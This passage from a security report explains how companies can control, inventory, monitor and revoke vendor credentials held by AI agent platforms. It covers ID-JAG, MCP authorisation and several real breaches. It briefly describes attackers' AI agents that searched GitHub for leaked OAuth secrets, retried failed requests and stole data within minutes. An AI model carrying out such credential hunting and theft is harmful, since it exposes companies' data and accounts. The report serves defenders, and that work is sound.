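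Reviewing requests takes time, and employees who are tired of waiting may use personal accounts instead. They may also paste in an API key, which avoids the review because it needs no consent screen. Approving a vendor doesn't make it safer either, as with Drift, which many companies had deliberately connected.

#### How ID-JAG works

A newer standard puts the decision in the organisation's identity provider, the service through which its staff log in to their work applications. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, explain that an ordinary OAuth connection runs directly between two applications and isn't visible to the identity provider. Their proposal, usually shortened to ID-JAG, changes the sequence:

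1. The support manager logs in to the agent platform through the company's identity provider, which gives the platform a signed statement of who she is.
2. The platform sends the statement back and asks for permission to reach another service, such as the customer database.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues an ID-JAG, a signed and expiring grant that names the manager, the platform and the database's authorisation server.
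4. The platform presents the grant to that authorisation server, which already trusts the identity provider for logins.
5. The authorisation server applies its own rules and issues an access token. It can give narrower access than the platform requested, or refuse.

The manager never sees a consent screen for the database, and the administrator has one record of which applications may connect to which services. If the administrator withdraws permission, the identity provider stops issuing grants. An access token already issued by the database's server may still work until it expires, because the identity provider doesn't control it.

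ID-JAG doesn't by itself prevent normal OAuth connections. If the database still accepts them, an employee can create one that the identity provider has no record of, so the administrator has to block them separately. ID-JAG also makes the identity provider more attractive to attackers, because anyone who controlled it could issue grants for any service that trusts it.

InfoQ (2026) reported in July that MCP's version of the method, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, was stable, although ID-JAG was still a draft in May. At its launch, Model Context Protocol listed Okta as the first supported identity provider and seven services that accepted the grants, including Asana, Figma and Linear. The list also included Atlassian, which described its own support as a private beta. In the same month, OpenID Foundation (2026) included the extension in an event that tested whether different companies'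 products worked together. A company whose vendors aren't among these early adopters still has to rely on blocking and approving ordinary OAuth connections.

### Current MCP authorisation rules

Under the July 2026 version of MCP, an application that requests a token must name the server the token is for, which helps each server recognise tokens meant for another. The application must also use PKCE, a check that stops someone who intercepts an authorisation code from exchanging it for tokens. PKCE protects only that exchange, so it doesn't help once a thief has copied tokens from a vendor's storage.

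The normal access tokens in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are still bearer tokens. MCP's authorisation rules apply only to servers that use its authorisation system, which is optional.

Many servers probably don't use it. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan cites a 2025 analysis by Astrix of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Those figures predate the current rules. They also count servers rather than users, so a few popular servers with good security could protect many people. But WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, wrote in September that implementers still widely omit two older requirements: naming the intended server and checking that the token matches it.

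### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's November 2026 paper combines several of these controls for agents that write code or operate cloud systems. It borrows from passkeys, which replace a person's password with a separate private key for each website. The user's device holds the keys, and the browser ensures that each one works only at its own site. An agent can't use a passkey, because every login requires a human gesture.

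In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. Suppose the furniture company's developer wants her coding agent to update the online shop:

1. The authenticator creates a key for the code-hosting service and drafts a mandate, which lists what the agent may do there and until when. The developer signs it with her own passkey.
2. The agent asks to make a change. The software that runs the agent, not the model, supplies the service's address from the live connection.
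3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the mandate marks the action as risky, such as publishing a package, the authenticator sends a summary to her phone and waits for her approval.
4. The authenticator signs the request. The service checks the signature and the mandate, and returns a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

An agent that passes work to another agent can give it only the same permissions or fewer. The authenticator also keeps a signed record of each action it allows or refuses.

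No full version of the design exists, and the paper reports no measurements of its speed, security or ease of use. The security argument is informal, and the paper leaves a mathematical check of the protocol to future work. It concludes that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two, which the author describes as qualitative judgments.

One of the three is the August 2025 attack on Nx's npm packages, which stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The paper argues that with the design in place, the attackers would have found no credentials on disk to steal. This is plausible if every service the developers used had adopted the design, but the malware could still have copied any API key left in a settings file.

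The authenticator is also meant to refuse requests from programs it did not launch. A malicious package that the agent installs might pass this check, because the agent started it. The mandate and human approval would then be the main limits on what the package could do. The author acknowledges that the process check is weaker on some computers and that people may approve requests without reading them properly.

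The threat model leaves out four possibilities:

- an attacker with administrator access to the developer's machine
- a physical attack on the secure hardware
- a compromised identity provider
- a person who knowingly approves a harmful action

None of the five incidents was a theft from a vendor's store of customer tokens, so the comparison doesn't test the design against a breach like Drift's. If a service accepts only ordinary tokens, the authenticator could get one through a broker and keep it from the model. Customers would then depend on the broker's security, as OpenCode's customers did.

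### The controls applied to four breaches

The entries below are inferences from the published accounts, except for Okta's network restriction, which did stop the Drift attackers. Each entry assumes the service offered the control and someone had set it up before the breach. This assumption favours network restrictions in particular, because they work only if the vendor connects from stable IP addresses.

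The harms considered here are the loss of customers' data at Drift, the loss of Vercel customers' secrets through Context.ai, the charges on OpenCode users' keys, and the theft of developers' credentials through Nx Console. Several entries for Drift and Context.ai are uncertain because neither company has explained whether the attackers could renew tokens or use the vendor's private key.

| Control | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | OpenCode Console | Nx Console |
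|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Reduced, where the chatbot didn't need support cases | Reduced, and perhaps prevented | Not affected: the thieves only needed to run models | Reduced: each stolen credential would have permitted less |
| Separate keys | Not affected: each customer already had its own token | Reduced, for keys that served a single project | Reduced: owners could have revoked one key without stopping other work | Reduced, for keys that served a single project |
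| Enforced spending caps | Not affected | Reduced, for stolen model keys only | Reduced: smaller bills | Reduced, for stolen model keys only |
| Network restrictions | Prevented, as at Okta | Reduced, for databases and services that refused unknown addresses | Prevented, if the thieves called from outside the Console | Reduced, but malware could still act from the developer's machine |
| Short-lived tokens | Reduced, unless the attackers could renew them | Reduced, unless the attackers could renew them | Reduced, if keys in the old system had already expired | Reduced, but the malware could use new tokens at once |
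| Administrator approval of OAuth applications | Not affected: customers had chosen to connect Drift | Prevented, if the administrator had refused | Not affected | Not affected |
| Sender-constrained tokens | Prevented, if the attackers couldn't use Drift's private key | Prevented, if the attackers couldn't use Context.ai's private key | Not affected: the providers required ordinary API keys | Reduced: copied tokens would have failed on other machines |
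| Workload identity federation | Prevented, if a stored key led the intruder to Drift's servers | Reduced: fewer cloud keys among customers' variables | Not affected: the providers required ordinary API keys | Reduced: fewer permanent keys to collect |
| Proxy that adds secrets | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected: the Console was itself such a proxy | Reduced, if the proxy kept keys on another machine |

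## Finding, revoking and taking responsibility for vendor access

A company can restrict or revoke only the access it knows about. The furniture company's support manager remembers connecting the mailbox to the agent platform, but she may not know that a colleague connected a note-taking app to the same mailbox last spring, or that a developer who has since left pasted a model key into a testing service. No single record shows all three, so the company has to combine several records to find them.

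### Building an inventory

| Where to look | What the company can find there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth grants in the mailbox, database and chat service | Applications that staff approved, usually with their scopes | Pasted API keys, and data the vendor has already copied |
| Key list at the model provider | Each key's name and age, and often when someone last used it | Who holds copies of the key |
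| Invoices and card statements | Vendors that charge the company, including some that no administrator set up | Free accounts, personal cards and the vendors' own vendors |
| Access logs | Connections in use, and the addresses they come from | Idle tokens, activity older than the logs, and anything that happens inside the vendor |

The OAuth grants are the best place to start because they identify the application, but searching them can be slow. In *Part 3*, Flores, Guetta and Skverer (2024) described a Google Workspace screen on which an administrator had to open each user's page separately and couldn't sort applications by installation date. In Slack, finding out who had installed an application meant going through thousands of log entries. Both products may have improved since then, and the three wrote for Astrix, which sells a tool for this work.

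A grant also doesn't show how the vendor logs in. Microsoft's Entra manages logins for Microsoft's cloud customers. Red Canary explains that a vendor can host an agent's template, called a blueprint, in Entra while the customer's account contains only an instance of it. When Compass Security (2026) tested the system, it could add credentials only to the blueprint. The customer's list therefore won't show how many secrets the vendor has created for the agent or how old they are. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an intruder who can add a credential to a blueprint can reach every agent based on it, at every customer, and that ordinary third-party applications carry the same risk.

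The key list is much more useful if the company creates a separate key for each vendor and names it after that vendor. If agents run on staff computers, the company has to search those computers too. GitGuardian points out that keys collect in settings files and in shell history, the record of commands typed on a machine.

For each connection, the company should write down who is responsible for it, which programs depend on it and where to revoke it, so that staff don't have to search for the right settings page during a breach.

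### AI products outside single sign-on

Many companies use single sign-on (SSO), which lets staff reach several applications through one company login, and treat its list of applications as their inventory. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reported in October that this list leaves out most products with embedded AI. In the environments studied, about 1,280 third-party products contained AI, and only about 282 were behind SSO.

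The figures come from a study by Reco, which sells software for finding and controlling such products. Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) lists three sources: data from its own platform on more than 260 AI agents and applications, an analysis of 500 published MCP servers, and public records of software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* adds that the platform data came from large enterprises. Reco's summary doesn't give the number of organisations or explain how the 260 agents and applications relate to the 1,280 products, so a typical company might have ten of these products or several hundred.

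The count also doesn't measure third-party NHIs. An AI product outside SSO may hold no credential for the company's systems, for instance if an employee only types questions into it, while a product behind SSO may hold a token for the whole mailbox. SSO records that the manager logged in to the agent platform, but not what the platform does with its token overnight. A company with every product behind SSO would still have to check its OAuth grants.

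Reco also estimates that small and mid-size firms have 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees, which would mean about eight at a furniture company with 20 staff. The company could get a better figure by asking its staff. It should ask about browser extensions and any workflows employees have built, since SecurityBrief UK notes that both can get access to business data without the usual software checks.

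### Monitoring vendor access

A stolen credential produces a valid login, so alarms triggered by failed passwords don't go off. The company has to look for unusual behaviour after the login instead. If the agent platform normally reads a few dozen messages for each complaint, a thousand messages in an hour should raise an alarm, even if complaints have doubled. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and GitGuardian also advise watching for one source that logs in as several applications, and for one application that suddenly asks for access to several services.

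Decoys can help a small company that has no one to watch its logs. The furniture company could leave a fake supplier key in the support mailbox and set an alert on it. No program needs the key, so any attempt to use it means someone has been searching the mail.

As with the export from Cloudflare, the best chance to catch an intruder often comes before the damage starts. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who used two stolen application accounts in a company's cloud. The attacker spent about 15.5 hours using the first account to list what the company had there, while the main series of deletions with the second lasted about seven minutes. Locks on some resources blocked part of the attack.

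Attackers' AI agents are fairly easy to spot for now because they send bursts of varied requests and retry quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed" but warns that this could change, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Google's researchers expected stealthier autonomous attacks to begin within three to six months. Even noisy activity can go unnoticed if nobody has set up an alert for it. WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the AI agent that copied its sales data in October.

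### Five minutes from search to theft

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) reported that attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. In one case, an agent found an application's client secret, logged in with it and stole data from the place where the victim stored other secrets. The theft began five minutes after the search started, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). When some of the agent's requests failed, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

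That article names ARTEX as the tool, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic software. Both accounts give the same time, but Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that it describes a single observed case, not an average. The time is also measured from the start of the search, not from the leak. The secret might already have been public for an hour or for three years, so a company that leaks a key may have more than five minutes to revoke it. But once an agent has found a working secret, a person will rarely be able to step in before the agent takes something.

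Manual revocation can be fast enough for thefts from vendors, since a person would have had several days to revoke the two model keys that Wiz traced. GitGuardian, which presents the case in the Help Net Security article, therefore goes too far in arguing that a company whose revocations wait in a ticket queue will always be too late. But a company can't know in advance which kind of thief it will face, so it makes sense to automate revocation for the most powerful credentials. For the first few minutes, it makes sense to rely on scopes and spending caps, which work before anyone has noticed the theft.

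### An emergency revocation, step by step

Suppose the agent platform announces one morning that intruders may have copied its customers' credentials. If the furniture company can afford to keep the agent running, it should work in this order:

1. Identify the credentials. The company lists everything the platform holds or has ever held. After the OpenCode breach, the security firm Safeguard told users to include keys that other administrators had added, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The company also lists the secrets a thief could have found with those credentials, such as the fabric supplier's API key in the mailbox.
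2. Issue replacements. The manager creates a new model key with a spending cap. She keeps it off the platform until the vendor confirms that the intruder is gone, because the intruder could copy the new key too.
3. Update the programs that use the old key. The testing tool and the colleague's spreadsheet add-on may need the new key as well as the agent, though each should really get its own.
4. Revoke the old credentials at the services that accept them. For the model key, that is the model provider's website, and for the mailbox token it is the email provider's list of connected applications.
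5. Test that the old credentials fail. A harmless request with the old model key should return an authentication error.
6. Search the logs, from the earliest possible date of the theft until the old credentials stopped working. The company looks for unexplained charges and unfamiliar models, and for any new keys, accounts or permissions the thief may have created. If it finds a new key, it starts again at the first step.

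This order doesn't work well for OAuth connections, because removing an application usually cancels the whole connection, including any new token. The manager has to revoke first and approve the application again later. She also can't test the old tokens, because the company never had copies of them. She can check that the application has disappeared from the email provider's list and ask the provider whether previously issued access tokens still work.

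A single credential missed during revocation can still give attackers access. Flores and colleagues describe how attackers stole Cloudflare credentials from Okta's support system in October 2023. Cloudflare missed four of them when it replaced the exposed credentials, and the next month the attackers used two of these, both belonging to integrations, to get into its source code and internal documents. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports a similar case in 2026, in which an attacker allegedly used secrets stolen a month earlier to compromise 73 of Microsoft's code repositories.

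#### When to revoke first

The procedure leaves the old credentials working while people update the programs that use them. If that takes three hours and a thief is spending $4,000 an hour on an uncapped model key, the delay costs $12,000. If the key has an enforced cap of $60 a day and can't be used to open stored files, the delay costs at most $60, and the company can take the time to avoid an outage.

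The company should revoke the database and mailbox tokens immediately, even if complaints have to wait, because it can't recover copied records. A courier might reasonably spend an hour replacing a token that reads only today's delivery addresses if revoking it first would stop all deliveries. Microsoft and GitGuardian advise revoking or replacing any secret exposed in public code, without waiting for evidence of misuse.

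#### What remains after removal

Removing an application ends its access through that connection, but the vendor and the thief may still have the customer's messages. The furniture company therefore has to warn the fabric supplier about its API key, even though the supplier never used the agent platform.

Deleting a secret from a file doesn't disable it either. In a GitGuardian test, an AI agent recovered an AWS key from a code repository's history even though a developer had removed it in the next change. The key would have kept working until someone revoked it.

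### Contracts, questionnaires and audits

The furniture company can't see an intruder inside the agent platform, so it depends on the vendor to report one. A contract can set terms for this:

- how many hours the vendor has to give notice, and whether the time runs from suspicion or from proof
- which credentials and dates the notice must cover
- how long the vendor keeps logs of token use, and how soon it must hand them over
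- which other vendors may hold the customer's credentials
- when the vendor must delete tokens and data after the service ends

The event that triggers the duty to notify makes a big difference. A duty to report only proven token theft would have left Context.ai's users without warning for weeks, because the company found the intruder well before it realised that tokens had probably been stolen. Short deadlines are feasible, since Northflank alerted its customers a little over two hours after Wiz warned it. By contrast, OpenAI waited about 16 days for Mixpanel's data on affected customers.

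A deadline doesn't help if the vendor hasn't noticed the theft. A company with 20 employees will also have to accept most vendors' standard terms, although it can compare them before signing up.

Customers often check vendors with security questionnaires, which Flores and colleagues criticise as snapshots that miss later changes. Audits are also limited, because they cover only the systems and dates in their scope. The WorkOS tool that the AI agent broke into ran on a legacy platform without the stronger protections of its replacement, so an accurate audit of the newer platform could still have missed the problem. Neither questionnaires nor audits show which applications the customer's own staff have connected.

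### What DORA, NIS2 and NIST ask

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology vendors, and the contracts must oblige vendors to help when an incident affects their service. Contracts for critical or important functions must also cover reporting duties and the firm's right to inspect and audit the vendor. The firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance. The register does not list credentials, so a bank could fill it in correctly and still overlook a token that an employee gave to a free app.

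The EU's NIS2 directive, applied through each country's national law, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. These organisations must manage security risks from their direct suppliers. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive sets no such fixed deadline for notifying customers. Its focus on direct suppliers also leaves a gap. For example, Context.ai was not a direct supplier of Vercel's customers.

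The furniture company is too small for NIS2 and isn't a financial firm, though a large courier or cloud vendor in its pipeline may have duties under the directive. If the company handles personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, vendors that process the data on its behalf must report any breach of that data without undue delay. The theft of a token arguably falls outside that duty if nobody has used the stolen token yet.

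The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a project in 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka take this as a sign that authoritative standards are coming. The project imposes no duties, and private companies can generally choose whether to follow NIST's guidance unless a contract or regulator requires it. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that many of the people writing AI law don't understand how access management works, and that access specialists don't follow the law closely enough. DORA's register of contracts has much the same weakness, although DORA isn't an AI law.

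### Who should be responsible

The argument for holding vendors responsible is that they control the stored tokens. Salesloft kept the Drift tokens, and its customers could not inspect the store or see the intruder in it. Better protection at Salesloft would have helped hundreds of companies at once. A vendor that has to pay for thefts also has a reason to delete idle tokens, which otherwise cost it almost nothing to keep.

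Customers, however, decide what to connect, and the same theft can do very different damage at different companies, as the Drift thefts did at Okta and Cloudflare. The vendor may also not know that a customer's mailbox contains a supplier's key. Context.ai made a similar argument when it pointed out that Vercel's settings had let an employee grant broad access. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare said it was responsible for its choice of tools.

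Making either vendors or customers solely responsible would give the other side less reason to be careful. If vendors paid for every loss, customers would have less reason to narrow a token's scope, and a small vendor might go bankrupt before paying them all. If customers bore the whole loss, vendors could save money on security at their customers' expense. The email provider, Salesforce and the model providers also bear some responsibility for missing controls and unsafe defaults.

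It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented at the time. The vendor would be responsible for protecting its token store poorly and giving late notice, and the customer for granting unnecessary access and leaving credentials active after a clear warning. In the 2023 case, Okta would be responsible for losing the credentials and Cloudflare for failing to replace four of them.

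This division is harder to apply to Vercel's customers, who had not given Context.ai any access. They could reasonably hold Vercel responsible for the variables it stored. Vercel could then blame Context.ai, but the only agreement between the two companies may have been the terms one employee accepted at sign-up.
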